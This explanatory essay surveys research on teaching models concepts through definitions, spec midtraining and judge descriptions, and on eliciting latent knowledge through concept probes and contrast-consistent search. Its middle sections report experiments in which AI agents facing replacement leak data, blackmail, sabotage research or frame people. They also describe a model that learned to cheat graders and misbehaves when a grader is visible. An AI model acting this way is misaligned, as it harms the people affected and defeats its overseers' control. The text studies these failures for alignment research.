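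In the vault example, where 98% of the labels were correct, the human simulator would have a PGR of 0 and the direct translator a PGR of 1. But calculating either score would require knowing about the 20 thefts that the labellers missed.

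## Can a strong model be taught a concept by its definition instead of by labels?

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the strong model learned only from its supervisor's labels. But someone who mistakes 91 for a prime can still explain what a prime number is, and a language model can read the explanation. Developers could therefore give the model a definition and hope that it applies the definition correctly to cases people can't label.

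Developers could put the definition in the prompt, next to the question. They could train the model on documents that explain the concept, so that it no longer needs the definition in the prompt. Or they could keep using flawed labels but tell the model, during training, what errors the judge of its answers tends to make, and later ask it to answer for a judge who doesn't make them.

### A definition in the prompt

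Putting a definition in the prompt requires no training. It works if the model can already apply the concept and its answer depends on the definition's wording. Some models respond to a more salient feature of the text regardless of the prompt.

Harris and colleagues, who ran the addition experiment with easily swayed evaluators, also tested political even-handedness. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, pairs of requests from opposite political sides and told it to treat all perspectives with equal rigour. An automated grader found the model even-handed on 82.0% of 1,350 pairs. This result alone doesn't show how much the instruction helped, since the model may have been fairly even-handed without it.

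Developers can also use a prompted definition to produce training data. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, a model receives the relevant rules along with each request and reasons about them in writing before it answers. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a second stage, a judge model that can see the rules scores new answers, and the developers train the model to produce answers that score highly.

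In the first stage, a model rather than a person applies the rules to each case. If it misapplies them, its mistakes go into the training data, just as a human labeller's would.

### The same examples with different documents

Developers usually train a language model first to predict enormous amounts of text, which is called pretraining, and then on examples of how an assistant should reply, which is called fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage in between, where they train the model on many computer-written documents about its Model Spec, which describes how the model should behave.

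In their simplest experiment, the fine-tuning examples were chats in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things or because they like American things. Li and colleagues wrote one spec for each reason and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

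The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper, more accessible things in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats learned the intended values less well.

Correct labels for the numbers from 13 to 38 similarly fit both "prime" and "looks prime". The cheese result suggests that a document could determine which of the two a model learns. But every cheese example was correct under both specs, whereas the labellers in the vault example called 20 glass copies diamonds. Those labels contradict a correct definition, and the cheese experiment doesn't show which of them a model given both would follow.

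### Agents that expect to be replaced

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and reads in the messages that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning examples were chats with one question and one answer, so they looked nothing like the tests.

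The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the ends justify the means. It also included Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers measured how often each model did something harmful.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spec training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning (deliberative alignment baseline) | 48% | 14% |
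| Documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to these last results. The baseline copies only the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, so the comparison doesn't show how well the full method would perform.

The documents also reduced the number of examples the models needed. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 did as well on about a fortieth of the examples. Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many examples if they included written reasoning, and a sixtieth if they didn't. But with the most data, Qwen3 reached almost zero harmful behaviour without the documents when the examples included reasoning, so enough examples could achieve what the documents did on that model.

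Needing fewer examples could matter a great deal for a concept that people can label only in easy cases, because correct examples of it are scarce. But the reduction was in examples of the right kind of behaviour, all of them correct as far as anyone knew.

### Rules and reasons

Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second added the reasons behind them, and the third split them into many narrower rules to match the second's length. Both longer specs led to better behaviour than the rules alone.

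The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found that models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify a harmful action. This was rarer when the training explained the reasons for the rules. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its policies this way 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

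In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they changed the examples instead of the spec. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, and tested it in three fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time.

They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and deleted that instruction before training. The assistant again behaved well in every transcript, but spent more effort explaining its ethical reasons. The model trained on these gave in about 3% of the time. The result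 was similar when the researchers cut all the datasets to the same number of transcripts.

Every transcript in both datasets would have had the same label, "behaved well". The difference in results came from the reasons, which a yes-or-no label leaves out.

Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma, such as whether to get round a safety procedure. The assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice produced as much improvement as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

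They then removed steps from the process that produced this dataset to see which ones mattered. In the last step, Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. The model gave in about 1% of the time with this step and 19% without it, so most of the benefit came from having a model compare a draft with a written standard. Claude Sonnet 4 could do that for ethical advice, where a capable reader can tell a good reply from a poor one, but it could not have improved a label for the diamond by rereading the definition of a diamond.

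### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories in which an AI behaves well. After this and a small amount of ordinary chat training, the model resorted to blackmail in 19% of tests, down from 65%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

The researchers aren't sure which part of the stories made the difference. Any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. They think Claude treated the tests as the opening of a drama and behaved as AIs in fiction tend to. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the stories changed what the model expected AIs to do and may not have taught it a definition.

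OpenAI tested that idea more directly and found little effect. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, another on 230,000 about AIs that choose the wrong one, and the third on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

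On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two copies with extra documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents showing bad behaviour did better than the copy trained on documents showing good behaviour. When the copies worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may make alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behave.

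OpenAI's result conflicts with Li and colleagues' findings less than it may seem to. OpenAI's documents described AIs facing choices but didn't teach a spec, and its researchers list teaching one as something still to try. OpenAI also didn't train its models on examples of good behaviour afterwards, and Li and colleagues' documents had much less effect without such examples. The result is harder to reconcile with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who got a large improvement from documents followed by generic chats. Their improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems.

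### Teaching traits to Gemini

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind adapted both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The team started from a short list of good traits and produced blog posts, emails, research papers and Reddit threads describing a world where Gemini has those traits. It also produced chats where the assistant shows the traits without mentioning them.

The tests were unlike the training chats. In one, Gemini played a therapist while another model, playing a deluded client, tried to get it to confirm the delusions. In another, an auditing model spent five turns trying to make Gemini violate a particular trait, changing its approach as it went. Training on the chats improved results on every safety test, with gains from mild to significant. Training on the documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from the chats.

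The team spent weeks on failed attempts to get the documents to work, and the models often lost other abilities. The team had more success when it started from a model that had not yet had chat training, and when the traits document explained how to weigh one trait against another and when not to follow one. It did not test these changes separately.

One of its mistakes bears on how a model learns the limits of a concept. To teach "appropriate agency", the team wrote examples in which the assistant asks for clarification of unclear requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" It had seen many cases where asking was appropriate and too few where it wasn't. The examples taught the model to ignore the word "appropriate", even though it was in the description.

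### Reciting a definition and acting on it

Some adults can state what makes a number even and still classify 798 as odd. Models can similarly state what a document says and still apply it incorrectly.

Google DeepMind measured recall by asking Gemini open questions such as "What are three important values?" and comparing the answers with the list of traits. Training on documents improved recall much more than training on chats. But the first models that could list the traits did not reliably show them in conversation.

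Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between recall and behavior. Models that recalled Claude's constitution better also tended to give better answers to open questions and to blackmail less often. The researchers also turned each of their documents into a chat, with a question about Claude's values and an answer taken from the document, and trained separate models on the two versions. The documents taught facts about the constitution better than the chats did. Their explanation is that a model learns most of what it knows from documents during pretraining, while a chat might just teach it that the assistant makes up answers on this subject.

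That correlation doesn't prove that recalling the constitution caused the better behaviour, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text may have improved recall and behaviour separately. The researchers also found that the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained after training on good examples, and even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. So a model may learn a definition as a fact about a character called Claude without fully adopting it.

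More recent reports from Anthropic are less hopeful. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey begins with practical reasons for concern, including cyberattacks by Claude and other systems on real people's computers and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues drew their figures mostly from fictional scenarios, and warned in May that their tests couldn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

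The apparent presence of a grader can be one of those narrow contexts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of them impossible to do honestly. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. Like the normal version, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if the prompt said it would be graded and there was a visible grader.

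### Describing the judge

Developers might be able to make use of a model's tendency to behave differently depending on who seems to be judging it. In evaluation-conditioned training, the method behind the addition experiment, each training prompt includes a description of the judge. If a bad answer is rewarded, the model can then attribute the reward to that judge instead of learning that the answer is always right. When the developers use the model, they describe a better judge than any described in training.

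Inoculation prompting, a related method, adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model connects the behaviour with the request. Harris and colleagues also want the model to learn from its flawed feedback how answers change as the judge gets better.

For the political test, Llama was trained on 6,300 replies, each with one of four slants ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt named the slant. Llama was then given the name of a slant that had not appeared in training, "unbiased", and a description of it as presenting all perspectives with equal rigour.

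| Model | Even-handed replies |
|---|---|
| Before the slanted training | 82.0% |
| Slanted training, no description of the judge | 49.8% |
| Slanted training, descriptions shuffled at random | 49.4% |
| Slanted training, correct descriptions | 64.8% |

The shuffled descriptions show that the extra text alone made no difference. The correct ones recovered 15.0 of the 32.2 points lost through the slanted training. The original model with the instruction in its prompt did better, though it refused requests more often, so the experiment is useful for developers who can't avoid flawed data. Harris and colleagues treat the scores as a rough indication because one Claude model did the grading and another had written the training replies.

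In the addition experiment, the model accepted 47.4% of wrong answers before training and 21.6% afterward, averaged over nine runs. Three of those runs showed little improvement. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six must have averaged about 9%. The method therefore worked well or hardly at all, depending on the random seed, and the researchers could tell which runs had failed because they knew the correct sums.

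They also knew how reliable the judge was, because their own program set its reliability. Developers with human judges would have to estimate it, and measuring how often a judge accepts wrong answers requires knowing which answers are wrong.

Harris and colleagues reply that it is easier to describe accurately how people give feedback than to give perfect feedback. That is true of some facts. For example, a developer can correctly tell a model that a labeller watched the vault through one camera for 30 seconds, without knowing which thefts the labeller missed. The model would then have to infer what difference a better view would make.

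Harris and colleagues also consider that a model might not believe in the better judge, and might instead take the description as a clue to which of the developers' real judges it is facing. No real judge can see through every trick with the camera, so a model told about a judge who can might simulate the most careful human available. They expect models to take a hypothetical judge at least somewhat seriously, but they are uncertain and have not tested this.

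### Could the researchers have labelled the cases?

In every one of these experiments, somebody or some program could recognise the right answer.

| Experiment | Concept in the text | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese (Li and colleagues) | Favouring affordable or American things | Which items and opinions the model preferred |
| Replaced agents (Li and colleagues) | Accepting replacement without doing harm | Whether it took a harmful action |
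| Temptations (Kutasov and colleagues) | Acting in line with the constitution | Whether it blackmailed, sabotaged or framed anyone |
| Traits (Google DeepMind) | A list of good traits | Tests of behaviour, including audits by another model |
| Politics (Harris and colleagues) | Being even-handed | Another model's comparison of paired replies |
| Addition (Harris and colleagues) | A correct sum | Adding two one-digit numbers |

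Even-handedness is the hardest of these to label. People may disagree about a particular pair of articles, but they disagree because the concept is vague, not because they lack computing power or observations.

The researchers were short of labels because they couldn't write an example for every situation an AI agent might meet, so they needed the model to extend a concept to cases they had not labelled. They could have labelled any of those cases if they had thought of it. But in the example of the diamond in the vault, people may look directly at a case and still label it wrongly.

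The models probably could have labelled most of the cases too. In one transcript, Claude wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail" and decided to do it anyway. Training with reasons changed what Claude did about blackmail, but Claude had shown little sign of trouble recognising it. Similarly, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts 8 as the sum of 3 and 4 can presumably add, but tends to agree with what it is told.

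This makes the results somewhat more relevant to eliciting latent knowledge than their topics suggest, since the hope there is also that the model already has the answer and only has to be trained to report it. But in these experiments a careful person would have given the correct answer too, so a model that had learned to satisfy a careful person would have scored just as well as one that had learned the concept.

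### A test with hidden answers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) make the same distinction in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Public benchmarks can measure failures such as deception and flattery, and AI agents that could check their progress on these benchmarks developed better fixes than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. For eliciting latent knowledge, the only check is often a person's flawed judgement, which misses mistakes.

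Researchers could test whether a definition can teach a model a concept that its supervisors can't label, if the correct labels are available from another source. They could use seven-piece chess positions, for example. Any club player can define what it means for a position to be a win for White with best play, but even grandmasters misjudge some of these positions. Researchers could check the model's answers against endgame tablebases, which list the correct results.

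The test could copy the cheese experiment. Researchers would ask players to label positions at a glance, then train two copies of a strong model on those labels. Before that training, one copy would get documents explaining that the labels are meant to record who wins with best play, and that players sometimes get this wrong. The other would get documents explaining that the labels record what players think. Both copies should give the same answers on positions the players judged correctly, so researchers would compare them on positions where the players' labels differ from the tables. If the first copy's answers matched the tables there and the second's matched the players' labels, the definition would have overridden wrong labels, which the documents in the cheese experiment never had to do.

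The researchers would also need to train a copy on labels from the tables. If even that copy did badly, the model would be too weak at chess, and they could learn nothing about definitions from its failure.

The people or models writing the documents and examples should be no better at chess than the labellers. Kutasov and colleagues and Google DeepMind both used a capable model to write and polish their examples. If such a model could give the right answers in a chess test, its examples would in effect give the student correct labels. Nobody should see the scores while choosing the training method, because a developer with an unlabelled concept couldn't use scores to tune the method or discard the three runs in nine that failed.

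Even a good result on chess would not show whether the words "the diamond is still in the vault" pick out the intended concept inside a different model. The chess concept also has an answer key, and since nobody has one for whether a drug helped Ana, developers could only hope that a method that worked on chess would work in her case too.

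## Can a definition be matched to what a strong model represents?

A definition explains words with other words. But the predictor, the model that forecasts what the vault's camera will show, works with numbers, and the definition of a diamond doesn't specify which of those numbers represent the diamond in the vault.

A model trained on a lot of human writing can use the word "diamond" correctly in conversation. But Christiano and colleagues expect that if models become harder to understand, it will become less clear whether a model's words express what it represents or just what it predicts a person would say. The essay *ELK Thought Dump* therefore treats eliciting latent knowledge as a problem of how to assign meaning.

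### From coordinates to "in the vault"

In Christiano and colleagues' example, people track the diamond's location with one variable, whose values include "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor uses a separate variable for each point in space to record what is there. A simple function can work out the people's value from the predictor's variables by going through the points until it finds the diamond, then checking which value covers that point.

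Suppose the vault covers the points with x from 0 to 5 metres, y from 0 to 4 and z from 0 to 3. A diamond at (2, 1, 1) is in the vault, and one at (40, 7, 1) isn't. If the predictor gives a 70% probability that the diamond is on the pedestal, 25% that it is elsewhere in the vault and 5% that it is on the street outside, the function adds the first two and returns 95% for "inside the vault".

The example assumes that someone already knows what the predictor's variables stand for. A real network might store u = x + y and v = x − y instead of x and y. A simple link would still exist, since x = (u + v) / 2, but someone would have to discover it, which can take a long time. People used thermometers for well over a century before physicists worked out that the temperature in kelvins of a gas such as helium is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its atoms.

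### When the familiar variables are missing

There may also be no simple link to find. Christiano and colleagues consider a proposal called imitative generalization, which searches for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. Ideally, the new picture would add facts, for example about transistors, and keep diamonds and robbers as they were. In the worst case, the best picture has no variable for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video very well but would have no obvious way to tell whether the diamond was there.

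An ontology mismatch is a difference between the categories a model uses and those people use. In an extreme mismatch, a model might represent only atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast social trends without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues find the atoms example useful but not very likely. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which a model's categories are neither finer nor coarser than people's and may have no short description.

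Ontology identification is the task of working out how a model's variables correspond to people's. Christiano and colleagues use the term for the special case in which the model predicts by calculating probabilities for a network of linked variables. In 2021 they didn't know whether this case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge. The 2026 theorems about honest and truthful answers assume no mismatch between the model's variables and people's.

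Christiano and colleagues see some reason for hope. They imagine aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe, along with the code that turns the simulation into video. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules ourselves, but perhaps only a few years to find the people and objects in the simulation, because the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. They aren't satisfied with this, because they want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model.

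### Too many mappings fit the labels

An argument from mathematical logic suggests that labels alone can't pick out the right mapping from a model's states to a concept. For example, a tiny predictor with five yes-or-no variables has 32 possible states. A mapping for "the diamond is in the vault" assigns yes or no to each state, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible mappings. If a teacher labels 20 of the states, 2¹², or 4,096, mappings still agree with every label. For any of the other 12 states, half of those mappings return yes and half return no.

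Wrong labels don't rule out a match either. If the teacher mistook a glass copy for the diamond in one of the 20 states, 4,096 mappings would still make everything the teacher said true, but the correct mapping wouldn't be among them. Gödel proved more generally that for any consistent set of sentences in standard logic, some way of assigning things to the words makes all the sentences true. A reporter could therefore work out what the teacher would say and then construct a reading of the predictor's states that agrees. It would technically be translating, but its answers would be no better than a human simulator's.

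One reply is that most of the 4,096 mappings are arbitrary lists of answers, and training can favour simple ones. Only ten mappings depend on a single variable, such as "variable 3 is on" or "variable 3 is off". If the labels were as unpredictable as coin flips, an irrelevant rule of this kind would match all 20 about once in a million tries, so a simple rule that fits them probably doesn't do so by chance.

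That deals with accidental matches, but the predictor may also have a variable for what a viewer will conclude from the video, perhaps because it has to forecast what the guards will do. This variable is just as simple as one for the diamond, and it matches the teacher's labels because the teacher also judges from the video.

A better reply is to use evidence from inside the predictor in addition to the labels. Interpretability researchers study what each part of a network responds to and affects, and developers could train a reporter on their findings, starting with small parts. Developers could also track each variable from when it first appears. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846. Similarly, a variable that forms just as a model learns to recognise cats is easier to identify then than in the finished network. A researcher at the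 Alignment Research Center describes a plan that also starts by monitoring training for new structure, though its purpose isn't to build a dictionary.

Researchers can't yet interpret large networks well enough to do this, and the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the researchers made. But those mistakes would be about how the network works, so they wouldn't automatically help a thief with a good glass copy.

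### Reading an answer or inferring it

A reporter could also learn to guess from part of what the predictor represents. Suppose the diamond was safe in 99% of the training cases where the vault's door stayed locked and its alarm stayed silent. The reporter may look up only the door and the alarm, which are easy to find, and infer that the diamond is safe. When a thief comes up through the floor, it answers "safe", although the predictor represents the diamond as being in the thief's tunnel. This reporter differs from one that simulates a person, because it relies on facts about the door and the alarm that a person might not know.

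Forbidding a translator to make any inferences would go too far, because a good translator has to work out some things that aren't represented directly. Anyone watching a film has to infer how much time passes between scenes, and a predictor that records the positions of twelve objects needn't have a variable for "fewer than twenty objects".

But if the diamond's position is between the vault's walls, the definition alone implies that the diamond is in the vault. Inferring this from a locked door requires assuming that burglars use doors. Developers could test which inference a reporter makes by changing the predictor's variable for the diamond's position and leaving the door and alarm alone. The reporter's answer would change if it reads the position, but not if it guesses from the door.

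A sophisticated reporter might detect the change, as in one of ARC's counterexamples, though one that merely takes shortcuts wouldn't need to. The more serious limitation is that developers need to find the position variable before they can change it, and after a severe mismatch there may be no such variable. The test is therefore useful for checking a proposed correspondence, but not for finding one.

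### Extending labels one case at a time

*Implications of automated ontology identification* (Flint et al., 2022) examines what would follow if somebody automated the whole task. It considers a hypothetical method that learns from correct labels for easy cases and has two guarantees. The method never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". It also answers "yes" correctly in at least one case outside the easy ones.

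Because such a method's "yes" is always right, developers could add the new case to the easy ones and run the method again with more labels. Each round might require a new predictor, perhaps trained on different sensors, whose calculations were useful for the remaining cases. If developers could always find one, and 1,000 of 10,000 cases were easy at first, they would need at most 9,000 rounds to label them all.

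Flint and colleagues find this implausible because some of the later cases would be so strange that people haven't decided how their concepts apply. For example, surgery might turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs would work, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. To extend "healthy" and "diamond" sensibly to these cases, a system would have to know what people value in dogs and diamonds, but its labels were answers to plain factual questions. It would need the same knowledge to recognize when to stop extending a concept. Flint and colleagues believe that no method can offer both guarantees from a limited set of easy cases, but they haven't proved it.

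Readers of *Implications of automated ontology identification* objected that repetition can't create information that the original labels lacked. The method treats its own guesses as if they were as good as those labels. If each round were 99% reliable and the rounds failed independently, the chance of completing 100 rounds without an error would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The reply was that developers could combine methods that use cameras, lidar and microphones. If two methods each wrongly answered "yes" 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would do so in only one of 10,000 cases. But the sensors observe the same world, and a trick that fools one may fool another.

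Another reader pointed out that a method can keep satisfying the second guarantee without becoming more capable. It could start with essays of up to 100,000 characters and learn to ignore a single space at the end. It could then label some essays of 100,001 characters, then 100,002, and so on forever, without ever handling a difficult essay.

The most convincing answer is to leave out the undecided cases. Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to questions with unambiguous answers, and whether a piece of glass is a diamond doesn't depend on anybody's values. The repeated method would never have to decide whether the mirrored dog was healthy. It would still have to recognise which cases were definite, but it may answer "no" whenever that is unclear, because a system searching for ways to protect the diamond can skip doubtful plans and choose one with a clear "yes".

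The remaining argument relies on the large assumption that there is an endless supply of suitable predictors. It is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises to extend every concept to every case, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody could detect a glass copy.

### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

These arguments describe what could go wrong with some possible model, but there is also evidence from a real one. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and the representations AlphaZero developed, even though it never trained on human games.

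Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for vectors in AlphaZero that represent chess concepts. A concept vector gives a weight to each number in one layer of the network, so that the weighted sum is higher when the concept is present. In one late layer, the vectors passed 99% of tests on new positions when the concept was which pieces were on the board, 92% when it was a strategic theme, and 76% when it came from the chess program Stockfish. About ten labelled positions were often enough to find a vector for a piece. Strengthening the vector for a strategic theme could make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses the concept.

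The 99% is unsurprising, because the network receives the positions of the pieces as input. The strategic themes are better evidence, since nobody gave AlphaZero those. If vault predictors are similar, the right mapping may be simple enough to find with a few labels, despite the billions of alternatives. But people could correctly label the positions in these tests, and chess players and AlphaZero at least share the same board and rules.

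In the same layer, positions from AlphaZero's own games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while the same number of positions from human games spanned 7,857. Schut and colleagues took this as a hint that AlphaZero had concepts human players lacked, and tried to teach some of these concepts to grandmasters.

### Grandmasters learning from a machine

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues had no definitions to start from. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse line it had considered, and searched for a vector of weights that made the weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations consistently higher along one line than the other. Each such vector was a candidate concept. The published version of their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports that they kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker AlphaZero could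 learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A test for novelty removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

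| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but because scores change by whole puzzles, that pattern implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report. No comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though they think world champions do that anyway. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

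In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, which weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Schut and colleagues roughly described the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, but warned that this description might not capture it. The grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 without being given any description. Like the chicken sexers, the players improved at recognising instances of a concept nobody had defined for them.

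Developers who want to ask about the diamond have the reverse problem. They start with the definition and need to match it to the internal states the model uses to forecast the video. In the chess study, the researchers could grade every puzzle because they defined the right answer as the move AlphaZero chose. To check a proposed match between "the diamond is in the vault" and a model's internal states, developers would have to compare the answers it gives with where the diamond really is, including in cases where everyone watching is wrong about its location.

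## Can the logical properties of a concept replace labels?

Developers who can't find out where the diamond is can still notice when two answers contradict each other, because the diamond can't be both in the vault and outside it. Definitions imply many constraints like this, and people can check whether answers satisfy them without knowing which answers are correct. For example, the definition of a prime implies that one prime never divides another. Someone who has labelled both 7 and 91 "prime" can divide 91 by 7 and learn that at least one of the labels is wrong.

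Such constraints can rule out most wrong sets of labels without ruling out all of them, so someone may still have to supply the right ones. Suppose someone labels both answers to each of ten unrelated yes-or-no questions true or false. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to do this. Requiring exactly one answer per question to be labeled true leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Only one of those is entirely correct, and another gets every question wrong.

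### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge using little more than this constraint. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text:

1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
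2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be its last word.
4. Use a probe, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a number between 0 and 1, to give each text a probability of being true. Call these p(x⁺) for "Yes" and p(x⁻) for "No".
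5. Adjust the probe's weights to reduce the average loss over all the questions.

The loss for one question is:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always returning 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is zero.

Suppose one probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If another probe gives "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9, the terms are (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 and 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is also 0.05. The final answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 for the first probe and 0.15 for the second. The probes give opposite answers but have the same loss, so we can't use the loss to tell which one is right.

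Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring both readings of the probe against the correct answers and reporting the better one. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels, in principle. If two statements get opposite labels, joining them with "and" must give a false statement, and joining them with "or" a true one. So if a model can evaluate such combinations, we could use them to tell which label means "true".

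Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. The researchers also put absurd answers at the start of the prompt, such as saying that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while its probe stayed above 82%.

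But the logic contributed little to these results. The researchers also tried a method that ignores the constraint and finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. It was right 70.1% of the time, only 1.1 percentage points below CCS.

### Every way of splitting the pairs

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the constraint, so it isn't specific to truth. For example, a probe could detect whether a question has an even number of letters. If it does, the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0, and otherwise it does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero on every question.

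The same thing happens with imperfect probes. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 doesn't change the loss on one question, so swapping the probabilities on any subset of the questions doesn't change the average loss. With ten questions, all 1,024 possible sets of answers can have the same loss.

This proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A real probe can use only a weighted sum of activations, and perhaps few features of a question are easy to read that way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features the method finds in practice.

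The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter model read film reviews, and added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Probes that had previously identified positive reviews well then did no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes instead split the reviews perfectly by the added word. In another test, the researchers randomly chose whether the prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The researchers point out that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, but that doesn't indicate whether the review was positive either.

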